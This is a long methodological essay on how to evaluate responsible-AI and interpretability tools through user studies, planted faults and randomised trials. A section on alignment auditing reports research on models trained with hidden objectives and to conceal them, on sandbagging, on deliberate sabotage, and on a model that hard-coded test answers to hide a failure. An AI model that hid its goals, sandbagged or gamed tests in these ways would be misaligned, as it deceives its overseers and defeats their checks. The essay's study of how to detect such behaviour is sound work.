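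All of these participants worked with tables of data and models trained to make one prediction. Many practitioners now build applications on language models, and an evaluator watching them has to change the procedure. Suppose a team uses Petri to decide whether a customer-service chatbot is honest enough to launch. The same test can produce a different conversation each time, so the evaluator should save one set of transcripts and give it to every participant. She can have experts read the transcripts beforehand and agree on which ones contain a lie.

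As with a SHAP chart, the evaluator can check whether the participant looks at what lies behind the judge model's scores, by counting how many transcripts he opens before he accepts them. She should also decide whether to allow AI assistants. Banning them would make the session unlike his job, but if he may use one, she needs a log of what he asked it. Otherwise she can't tell whether she is measuring his understanding or the assistant's.

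### Why a pleasant tool can lead to worse decisions

A clear chart gives its user a plausible answer early, and she may then stop looking. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) explains this with bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited time and attention and so settle for an answer that seems good enough. A diner does this when he orders a popular dish without reading the whole menu. The habit becomes a problem when the plausible answer is wrong, such as the conclusion that 38-year-olds earn unusually well.

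In an experiment with 119 practitioners, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues found that people with ready-made charts spent about a fifth as long on the task as people without them and gave answers that were 17% less accurate. The comparison group had to find or write code for any charts they wanted, which accounts for some of the extra time and may also have made them think harder about the data. In a further analysis, lower confidence and lower usability ratings tended to go with more accurate answers, so relying on a satisfaction survey would have favoured the sessions with less accurate answers.

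More information can also distract people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people, only some of whom could see a model's inner workings. Seeing more of the model could make people more likely to follow it when it was wrong, apparently because they had too much to take in.

An evaluator should therefore measure understanding with questions that have right answers, and keep those results separate from ratings of ease or satisfaction. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues wrote their answer key before scoring anyone and accepted any wording that identified the key point. They also included questions in the tutorial to check whether people understood the ideas behind the tool. Seven of the ten practitioners struggled with one of these ideas, the probability of each category before the model has seen any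 evidence. They could still use the tool to answer later questions where it mattered, a distinction that a single score would have hidden.

For Fairlearn, the lending case offers ready-made questions:

| Question | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Which sex does the original model wrongly reject more often? | Men, at 35% compared with 27% | Reading the results |
| The equalized odds difference is 8 points. Does this number alone show that the model treats women worse? | No, because it gives the size of a gap and not its direction | Understanding the measure |
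| Retraining cuts the difference to 1 point. Does this mean fewer wrongful rejections of women? | No, they rise from 27% to 32% | Judging the consequences |

Participants should also rate their confidence in each answer. If their average rating is 6 out of 7 for both right and wrong answers, their confidence does not indicate whether they have understood.

### What a dozen sessions can establish

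A small observational study can prove that a failure occurs. If a toolkit's makers claim that any data scientist can use it correctly without training, one competent data scientist who misreads it refutes the claim. Think-aloud sessions can also show why the failure occurs, which helps the makers fix it. A warning to "check your results" would not have helped the participant who tested the spike at age 38, because he was already trying to be careful and didn't know that his check used the same faulty data.

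Such a study can't show how often the failure occurs. One participant in 11 noticed the duplicate categories. Even if those 11 had been a random sample of data scientists, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 41%. For the 12 in 30 who took fairness toolkits at face value, the range would be about 23% to 59%. Neither group was a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater. Balayn and colleagues recruited some participants from the toolkits' own discussion channels and paid nobody, so the group probably included more enthusiasts than a typical company would. Most of the evidence also comes from a few countries. Only nine of the 161 industry studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included participants from Asia.

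Nor can the sessions show whether a product improves, because they end before anyone has to act on the results.

### Should the tool slow people down?

One of Kaur and colleagues' participants complained that the charts encouraged fast thinking when every detail in them required slow thinking. The researchers agreed, and want designers to build tools that make people think carefully. Designers can do this by adding deliberate friction, a step that slows users down where a quick answer is likely to be wrong. For example, a fairness toolkit could require users to choose a metric and type a reason before it displays any results, so that they can't run every metric and pick the most flattering one.

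Ease of adoption still matters, because a tool can't help practitioners who don't use it. Practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' study said they considered ease of adoption and compatibility with their existing code when choosing a toolkit. One newcomer could imagine running a quick check and finding a problem he had not thought of. He might never run the check if it took all afternoon. But Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues say that a toolkit that is easy to start using is also easy to use irresponsibly.

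Making a tool harder to use doesn't necessarily make people think, either. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues expected practitioners to engage more deeply with interactive tools, which let them change an input and watch the prediction respond. These tools took more mental effort and received lower usability ratings, but people still gave inaccurate answers. Finding the right menu takes effort that users could otherwise spend wondering what is special about the age of 38. It therefore seems best to make installation and calculation as easy as possible, and to put the friction where the user has to make a judgment.

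Whether that is worth the lost users depends on how many teams would use each version and how many of those would choose well. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 teams would use an easy toolkit, and 30% of them would choose a suitable metric. Twelve teams would get a sound result and 28 a misleading one. If only 20 teams would use a version that makes them justify their choice, but 60% of those would choose well, there would still be 12 sound results but only eight misleading ones. The slower version is better if a misleading result does more harm than no result, as it may when a lender shows it to a regulator. But Balayn and colleagues also found that newcomers became more critical as they gained practical experience and explored the toolkits' guidance. The easy toolkit would give more teams that experience, and some of the 28 might learn to choose better by next year.

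## Planting known faults and counting how many are found

Watching data scientists use a toolkit shows what mistakes they make with it, but not whether they would have done better without it or how many problems everybody missed. An evaluator can learn both by planting known faults and comparing the number found by people who have the tool with the number found by people who don't. Kaur and colleagues planted faults in their census data, but every participant had an interpretability tool, so the study had no comparison group.

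### How to run the study

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a fairness toolkit helps data scientists find faults in loan models. She needs faults that occur in real work, which she can collect from interviews, as Kaur and colleagues did, or from a company's records of past mistakes. If she takes them from the toolkit's own list of features, the toolkit is bound to look good. One realistic fault is that somebody filled in missing incomes with the average, and most of the missing incomes were women's. She puts this fault into the training data of some models and leaves others clean.

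Next she confirms that the fault is there, since a model may not pick up a change in its training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe one way to check in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to judge the age of bones in X-rays of hands, after pasting a hospital's tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty, so that a model could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. To test for this, they took images that the model had placed in other age groups, added the tag, and counted how many moved to the pre-puberty group. They treated a model as faulty if more than 85% moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for every false clue they tested.

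The investigators must not know which models are faulty or what kind of fault to expect. Some get the toolkit and the others get the usual tools, here Python, with the same data and the same amount of time. The evaluator also decides beforehand what counts as finding a fault. "Something is odd about income" could describe almost any loan model, so she might require investigators to say which incomes are wrong and whom the error affects. Somebody who doesn't know who had the toolkit then marks the answers.

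The tool's marginal value is the difference in success:

Marginal value = share of planted faults found with the tool − share found without it

Suppose 40 data scientists take part, half of them with the toolkit, and each examines two faulty models and one clean one. With invented results:

| | With the toolkit | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 28 of 40 (70%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 25 points |
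| Clean models wrongly flagged | 8 of 20 (40%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 25 points |

The toolkit's marginal value is a 25-point rise in the detection rate, but the false alarm rate rises by just as much. Whether the toolkit is worth having depends partly on how common the fault is. Two-thirds of the models in the study had it. If a company had 100 models and only ten had the fault, staff with the toolkit would find seven of the ten and wrongly flag 36 of the 90 clean models, so only 16% of their warnings would be right. Staff without it would find four or five and wrongly flag 13 or 14, so 25% of their warnings would be right. If the evaluator had tested only faulty models, she would have measured the improvement in detection but missed the rise in false alarms.

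### Early studies with people

Some of the best-known studies in this tradition use faults that the models already had instead of planted ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software for testing language models one ability at a time. Eighteen people with some experience of such models spent two hours testing one that judged whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. A model that can't handle negation may treat "How can I become a biased person?" as a duplicate of the same question about becoming unbiased. Six people worked unaided, six got a list of abilities to test, and six got the list and software that generates many examples from a template.

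| Average per person | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Having three groups separates the effect of the list from that of the rest of the tool. People with the full tool found four more bugs than those without it, and the list alone accounts for 3.3 of the four. A team that could not install the software might therefore get most of the benefit from a printed copy of the list. But with six people in each group, the small difference between the list and the full tool may be due to chance.

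Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, which could have inflated the count, but someone who had written no tests gave nearly identical ratings overall. There was no way to know how many bugs all 18 participants had missed. CheckList's developers also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial model that classifies text as positive or negative. The team already tested this model thoroughly, but still found many bugs it had not known about. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and five hours of concentrated testing with expert help might have found some of the bugs without CheckList.

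Adebayo and colleagues did plant their faults. As well as the X-ray models, they trained models to recognise dog breeds, and some of these models relied on a false clue. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend deploying the dog-breed models. They warned only some participants about possible false clues. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions. The table shows the median recommendation, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

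| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Important pixels highlighted | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People without a warning never clearly rejected a faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are ineffective when the user doesn't know what to look for. This may be slightly too harsh, because highlighted pixels and named concepts lowered the rating of faulty models from 4 to 3, while normal models stayed at 4. But a practitioner who rates a model 3 out of 5 hasn't stopped its use. Only people who had both a warning and the named-concept method rejected the faulty model, and that method requires the user to name the suspicious concept first. People shown the influential training images were equally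 lukewarm about the faulty and normal models.

When the researchers examined the explanations themselves, they found that pixel-highlighting methods tended to mark the hospital's tag even when the model did not use it. A radiologist who trusted such a picture might reject a sound model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued that some explanations may still reveal unknown false clues, and proposed a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. Both papers could be right, since an explanation can contain a trace of the fault that people don't notice.

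*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested Domino and PlaneSpot, two tools that search for groups of images on which a model fails. Fifteen computer science students looked at sets of 20 images and described where they thought the model did badly, for example on "broccoli on pizza". For comparison, they also saw random samples of the model's mistakes. They did not know which method had produced each set.

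The model's weaknesses were natural, so the researchers had no list of right answers. They checked descriptions by collecting new images that matched them. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to check. People were right 35% of the time when shown random mistakes, 49% with PlaneSpot and 73% with Domino. Domino's marginal value was therefore 38 points, and PlaneSpot's was 14, which could easily be chance. Some of the researchers had helped to create PlaneSpot, so a bias towards their own tool can't explain why Domino did best.

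Participants found the two tools' sets about equally easy to describe, and easier than random mistakes. But a set that was easy to describe could still mislead. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct only 60% of the time. The tools pick out images on which the model fails, so a set can consist of snowy photographs even if the model works well on most snowy photographs. A company that trusted the set might spend months collecting winter photographs it didn't need. Three people saw each set, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the sets.

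Johnson and colleagues checked people's claims on new data. This method works for faults that nobody planted and shows which claims are false, but it can't detect faults that everyone missed.

### From blinded teams to investigator agents

The models in these studies each did one narrow job. A general-purpose language model may have a fault that appears only in certain conversations, and its auditors can't list every conversation in advance. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) therefore made finding a planted fault into a game. One group of researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams that didn't know the objective tried to uncover it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Three of the four teams found it.

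This result shows that skilled people can find a hidden objective, but it is weak evidence of how often they would. Even if the teams were a random sample of auditors, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The teams also examined no harmless models, so they could not raise a false alarm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included three harmless models among five. In the first phase, its auditors flagged all three and classified only one of the five models correctly.

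Repeating a game with the same people would not narrow the range, because they already know the answer. New teams vary in skill, and there are too few expert auditors to recruit hundreds. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* addressed this with an investigator agent, an AI that examines another model using a given set of tools. Researchers can run the agent hundreds of times from the same starting point, without memory of earlier attempts, and compare its average success with and without a tool.

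The agent solved Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The agent needed both interpretability tools and a way to search the training data to solve the game at all. Anthropic had also used the same game while developing the agent, so the results may be better than they would be on a new model.

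### AuditBench

One game with one hidden objective can't show whether a tool works on other faults. To test tools on a wider range, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter their users, some favour Russia's interests when they discuss policy, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team trained each behaviour into a Llama model in two ways, either with thousands of conversations that demonstrate it or with documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Each behaviour therefore appears in four models.

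To confirm that the behaviours were present, they tested each model in 50 situations that should bring out its behaviour. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. They also found a fault they had not meant to plant. An error in the training data had taught many of the models to write the user's next message, which happened in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled. They corrected the data, retrained the models and ran every experiment again.

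The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. In the comparison configuration it could only chat with the model under test, and in the 12 others it could chat and use one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model judged whether any was right. The investigator examined every model 16 times in each of the 13 configurations, for a total of 896 investigations per configuration.

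Black-box tools change how the agent questions the model, and white-box tools read or alter the model's internal activity. Three of the black-box tools also have an assisted version, in which a second AI model writes a large and varied batch of inputs for the agent. Another configuration gives the agent reports from Petri.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
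| Nothing | 35.5% | |
| The best tool, an assisted black-box tool | 58.0% | +22.5 points |
| The other two assisted black-box tools | 53.2% and 51.6% | +17.7 and +16.1 points |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5% to 35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 points |
| Reports from Petri | 30.9% | −4.6 points |
| The worst tool, a white-box tool | 22.3% | −13.2 points |

If all 896 investigations were independent, each success rate would have a margin of error of about three points. The real uncertainty is larger because success depends heavily on which behaviour was planted. With chat alone, the agent found that a model was protective of animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but found that a model deferred to users even when they were wrong in only 17 of 64. A different list of 14 behaviours could have produced a different average. The benefit of the best tool is probably too large to be explained by the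 choice of behaviours, but a difference of half a point is too small to show that one tool is better than another.

Petri's result looks worse than it is, because the agent's reports came from Petri's standard set of scenarios, which mostly involve high-stakes sabotage and were never meant to cover every behaviour in the benchmark. With these reports, the agent detected the deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but the concern for animals in only 37, down from 60. Several of the people who built AuditBench had also helped build Petri, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

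Success rates differed even more between ways of planting, which the averages don't show. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training in concealment, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts, averaged across configurations, and the best tool reached 86.6%. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the average was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. An evaluator who had tested the best tool only on models trained with documents would have recommended it confidently, and might have been wrong about the models that matter.

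### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. The transcripts suggest three causes.

In two-thirds of the attempts in which a simple black-box tool was available, the agent never used it. When it did use one, it often chose uninformative inputs. The assisted version reliably exposed certain behaviours that the agent found in only about 15% of attempts with the simple version. Assistance helps because a second model does the part of the work that the agent does badly.

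A tool can also draw the agent away from a better approach. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, which agents without the reports almost never raised. The worst tool in the benchmark made models report faults they did not have, and the agent then spent its time on these.

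Even with good evidence, the agent may not work out what it means. When one model could not solve a programming problem, it hid this by writing code that gave the right answers only to the examples in the test. A sparse autoencoder found features in the model's internal activity related to the format of programming competitions. Despite this strong hint, the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's reports described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

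People do the same. For example, a participant in Kaur and colleagues' study saw the spike at age 38 and decided that it made sense. The three causes need different repairs, so an evaluator should record more than the final answer. She can log whether the investigator opened the tool, which leads came from it, and whether he ever stated the right explanation. Better charts might help an investigator who misreads the tool, but they won't help one who never opens it.

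Tools made a large difference on one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts. With the sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, and with each of three other tools in 14 or 15. However, this was one of 12 models that the researchers had used while developing their tools, so the result may overstate how well the tools work.

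### Whether planted faults stand for real ones

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it in ways that interpretability tools can detect, whereas a fault that emerges during ordinary training may leave traces that are more spread out. They therefore vary how they plant behaviours and distrust any tool that works on only one kind of model. This seems the best option available, but the faults are still planted deliberately, and nobody knows which way of planting them produces faults most like natural ones.

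A planted fault can also be too weak. For *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) wanted to use some of AuditBench's smaller Qwen models, and decided in advance what would count as a clear fault. A model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and much more often than the original Qwen did. Seven of the 13 models they checked passed. AuditBench's main results come from the larger Llama models, so this doesn't overturn them. But if a model hardly ever shows its planted behaviour, an investigator who doesn't report it has arguably made no mistake, and the evaluator would still score it as a miss.

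Evaluators can instead study behaviours that nobody planted, but then they again don't know which ones the model really has. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues did this with Petri in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026). They gave its auditor model an extra resource, either a real software project or transcripts of how the model under test had behaved on a related benchmark. They measured three behaviours: obeying harmful instructions, supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user, and cheating on impossible coding tasks.

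The resources had a consistent effect only on cheating. The software project lowered the average cheating score for one pair of models from 4.8 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale. The transcripts raised scores for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1, but a short summary of the benchmark had most of the same effect without them. When the researchers described the cheating differently, the effect of the transcripts disappeared. Slater and colleagues advise careful piloting because small choices in the set-up change the result so much. Their scores also partly reflect how often the auditor brought out the behaviour, and without a known truth nobody can tell which set-up measured the model most accurately.

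All 56 of AuditBench's models have planted faults, so it can't measure how often a tool leads the agent to report a fault in a model that has none. Including clean models would help, though even the original Llama has some odd behaviors, and an agent that reported one of these would be hard to call wrong. The agent also gets ten guesses. In a real audit, a company that received ten suspicions, perhaps one of them right, would have to investigate them all. Later users can at least be strict about which reports they count as correct. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used AuditBench's investigator in 30 sessions per model and gave credit only if the final report named the specific preference, such as one for owls. A report that the model seemed biased counted as a failure.

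A public benchmark makes it easy to compare new tools with old ones, which was never possible with a human game. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a method for training models to report their learned behaviours, and the method outperformed all of AuditBench's own tools. Toolmakers may gradually fit their tools to these 14 behaviours, a risk that benchmark makers could reduce by keeping some models secret.

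An AI investigator's results may not apply to people. Anthropic's researchers found that their agents shared some of the failings of human auditors but also had trouble keeping track of a long investigation, which a person taking notes would not. They say this limits what the agents can show about which tools would help people. A tool that gives an agent too much text to handle might still suit a patient expert. Another might return a hundred examples, which an agent can read in seconds but an expert might never read. The results may also go out of date as agents improve. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use a tool well, in which case the simple tools would look better than they do now.

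Practitioners seem to share these doubts. Participants in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) wanted to know how reliable the auditing agents were, whether their knowledge covered current attacks, and whether their suggestions were becoming repetitive.

In practice, a person and an agent often work together, and the pair can do much better than the agent alone. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, mixed two harmless models with three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work openly. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found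 it by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. Testing the automated auditor alone would therefore have underestimated how useful it was to him. Measuring what it adds would also require knowing how many saboteurs he could have caught without it.

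## Comparing people who have the tool with people who do not

Planted faults show whether a tool helps people find a problem. To learn whether it changes what they build, an evaluator can give the tool to some practitioners, withhold it from others, and compare their work. The evaluator should choose at random who gets it, because this balances confounders between the groups on average. These include how much people already care about fairness, as well as factors nobody thought to measure.

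Suppose she recruits data scientists from several lenders. Everyone gets the same loan data and one day to build a model they would be willing to defend to a manager. Half also get the toolkit.

### What the comparison group gets

If the comparison group gets nothing, the difference between the groups includes the effects of everything that came with the toolkit. A data scientist who receives a package called Fairlearn may check men's and women's error rates only because the name reminded her to. The check is still a benefit, but a note from her manager could also have prompted it.

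The comparison is tougher if people without the tool get a plain document, such as two pages that explain why error rates may differ between groups and how to compare them. Any remaining difference in results then comes from the software. This matters because in the CheckList experiment, a list of abilities to test accounted for most of the extra bugs that people found with the full tool.

Comparing the tool with a rival suits a company that has decided to buy one and needs to choose between them. But if both groups do equally well, the evaluator can't tell whether both tools work or neither does. She could run three groups if she has enough participants. Otherwise, the document is usually the better comparison, because any company could write one almost for free.

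### Assigning people, tasks or teams

Assigning individuals to work with or without the tool is simplest, and it suits a tool that one person uses alone for an afternoon. But data scientists vary in skill, and a group of 20 can easily end up with more than its share of good ones. Assigning tasks avoids this problem. Each person does several tasks, a coin toss decides which ones she does with the tool, and the evaluator compares her work with and without it. This works only if the tool's effect ends when she stops using it, as it probably does with code-completion software. Someone who learned from a toolkit to compare error rates will remember to do so on later tasks without it, so the comparison would understate the toolkit's effect.

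A card game or workshop guide affects a team through its discussions, so the evaluator has to assign whole teams, rather than individuals, to the tool or the comparison group. She may also need to assign whole teams when colleagues share an office, because a free library such as Fairlearn is quick to install and someone in the comparison group may hear about it from a colleague. To keep the comparison group from using the tool, she can choose teams that rarely meet and promise that group the toolkit once the study ends. She can also log which packages people use to check whether anyone used it anyway.

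Sometimes researchers can't prevent a comparison group from using the tool. When Demirer and colleagues studied AI coding tools, many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately, so the researchers took their comparison group from a year earlier. With this approach, anything else that changed during the year could affect the result.

The evaluator should compare people according to the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the tool. Dropping those who never opened it would leave only the keen ones in the tool group. However, this method makes the tool's effect harder to detect when some of that group don't use it or some of the comparison group do. Suppose a toolkit raises a data scientist's chance of building an acceptable model by 30 points if she uses it. If a fifth of the toolkit group ignore it and a fifth of the comparison group get hold of it,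 the difference between the groups shrinks to 18 points (30 × (0.8 − 0.2)). Detecting that takes nearly three times as many people as detecting a 30-point difference.

### Scoring what people built

A script can calculate the finished models' error rates on loan applications that no participant has seen. Other questions need judges, such as whether a data scientist gave a sound reason for her choice of fairness metric. The judges shouldn't know who had the toolkit, so somebody has to remove its charts and name from the files first. At least two judges should score each piece of work, and the evaluator should test the scoring on practice examples before the study begins. If the judges barely agree, their scores will hide real differences between the groups.

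Participants can't be blinded to which tool they have, and those with a new toolkit may try harder. Giving the comparison group a document and telling them that they are also testing a method reduces this problem.

### How many people it takes

Researchers usually want 80% power and a 5% significance level. The first means that they would detect a real effect of the expected size in four studies out of five. The second means that if the tool did nothing, they would wrongly report an effect in one study out of 20. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the approximate number needed is:

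People per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the shares with the outcome in the two groups, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Suppose 70% of data scientists with the toolkit notice a serious disparity, compared with 40% of those without it. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.09, or about 40 people per group. If the evaluator instead measures the share of their models that a regulator later finds discriminatory, and the toolkit reduces that share from 5% to 3%, she needs 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0291) / 0.0004, or about 1,500 people per group.

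If the evaluator assigns whole teams instead of individuals, she needs even more people. Members of a team share a manager, data and habits, so a second member's result adds less information than a stranger's would. She has to multiply the number of people by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of the team and r is the correlation between members' results. With teams of five and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.8.

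| Outcome | Without the toolkit | With it | People per group, assigned singly | People per group, in teams of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices a serious disparity | 40% | 70% | 40 | 72 (about 15 teams) |
| Builds a model later found discriminatory | 5% | 3% | 1,500 | 2,700 (540 teams) |

This assumes that each person produces a separate result. If a team of five builds one model together, the team counts as one result, so the second row requires 1,500 teams per group.

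An evaluator with 100 participants therefore has good reason to measure an intermediate outcome. If she measured the rare final outcome instead, with 50 people per group, she would expect two or three discriminatory models from one group and one or two from the other, and would have less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting the difference. The trial could also be more misleading than no trial, because a gap would have to reach nearly eight percentage points to be statistically significant. Any significant effect she reported would therefore be at least about four times the true effect.

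She can somewhat reduce the number of people she needs. Measuring the size of the gap in error rates usually takes fewer people than recording only whether the gap is acceptable. She can also test everyone beforehand. If people's earlier scores have a correlation of 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier scores roughly halves the number she needs. Even with both steps, studying a rare harm still takes many people.

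### An experiment with datasheets

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data. She gave 23 machine learning engineers a brief from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". The engineers also received 171 photographs, of which about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, got a datasheet as well. Everyone had about 25 minutes to explore the material while thinking aloud and come up with a plan.

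Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical issue unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If datasheets had no effect, about one in five studies this size would still show a gap at least this large. A study this small would also usually fail to detect a true difference as large as 70% versus 40%.

One engineer in the datasheet group never opened the datasheet and mentioned no ethical issue even when asked directly. Boyd kept this person in the group. Leaving them out would have raised the group's rate from 64% to 70%.

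All 12 engineers without a datasheet named an issue once the interview began. Boyd suggests that they may have noticed problems earlier but thought them irrelevant to the task. In that case the datasheet showed people that ethics was part of the job, rather than making them more perceptive. She would count that as a success, which it would be if it also led people to speak up at work.

Engineers who read the datasheet were told that the photographs showed mostly white men, one of the problems they might otherwise have had to notice themselves. The experiment therefore shows what a datasheet can do when it discloses such problems, and a company documenting its own data may disclose less. A third group given the same facts in an ordinary paragraph would have shown whether the format mattered. Boyd also coded the recordings herself and could see in them which engineers had a datasheet. The sessions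 took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds.

Boyd measured awareness and, to a lesser extent, spoken plans. The four engineers who considered replacing the photographs with another dataset all had a datasheet. But being aware of a problem didn't guarantee a good plan. One engineer without a datasheet proposed correcting the racial imbalance by automatically darkening the skin of white people in the existing photographs.

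### An experiment with Farsight

*Farsight* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a tool for people writing prompts for a language model. The tool shows news reports of similar applications going wrong, and uses a language model to suggest who might use the new application and whom it might harm. The full version lets users edit these suggestions and add their own in a branching diagram, which Farsight Lite leaves out.

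Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 42 Google employees to Farsight, Farsight Lite or a plain document that combined two existing guides to anticipating harm. First, each person spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser, without help. They then used their tool or document on software for detecting toxic messages. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

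| | Change in harms listed without help | Change in rated likelihood or severity |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight (14 people) | +2.42 | Not significant |
| Farsight Lite (14 people) | +3.00 | Not significant |
| Plain document (14 people) | −0.14 | Not significant |

This design is better than Boyd's in two respects. The comparison group had a realistic alternative, and the seven people who rated the harms didn't know which group had identified them. Comparing the first and last tasks also shows what people had learned, because nobody had a tool for either.

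However, the ratings are close to useless because the raters disagreed so much. On kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. When three of them considered the possibility that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, one gave it the lowest score for likelihood and another gave it the highest. Wang and colleagues report that the quality of the harms stayed the same, but raters who disagree this much could easily have missed a change.

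The researchers also tested only whether each group's change differed from zero, not whether the groups differed from one another. A significant change in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ, although the difference here is large enough that a direct test would probably have found it. In a second part of the study, the researchers compared the tools directly by having 28 people use both the document and one version of Farsight. Participants listed about four more harms with Farsight, but that count included harms that the language model had written and participants had only selected, so it partly measures how much the software produces.

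The assignment was also not entirely random. Some volunteers had only an hour, and all the one-hour sessions were for Farsight or Farsight Lite, so these volunteers could not end up in the document group. Everyone worked for the same company. The last test came immediately after participants used the tool, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasted even a week. In the paper's discussion, the full tool is also rated above the light one on every measure, which doesn't fit the figures of 2.42 and 3.00.

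Farsight's evaluation measured awareness of harms. It could also have measured a product, because participants worked on a prompt for the toxicity detector before they listed its harms. The researchers could have asked participants to revise the prompt afterwards, then run both versions on the same messages and counted each version's mistakes. Some participants thought of safeguards, such as letting people appeal when the software removes their posts. Others complained that the tool frightened them without suggesting what to do.

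Few evaluators have run such experiments since. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 designers about a set of cards and other materials on values and harms. They then moved the toolkit into software that designers already use, and observed and interviewed 12 more designers. Participants found the toolkit clear and valuable, and said it made them reflect. Without a comparison group, the researchers can't tell how much the designers would have reflected if somebody had simply asked them to. The largest controlled comparison from 2026 in this field, AuditBench, used AI agents as its investigators. No one in these studies randomly assigned practitioners to a responsible-AI tool and tested the product they built.

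### What coding assistants teach

Researchers have tested AI coding assistants far more thoroughly than tools for responsible AI. The question is simpler, since a company mainly wants to know whether its developers get more done, but studies show that the answer depends heavily on how researchers measure productivity.

In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. According to an update from METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (margin of error from 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Dubach, in a commentary on the trial, calls the 39-point gap between the measured effect and the developers' estimate the most important number in the paper.

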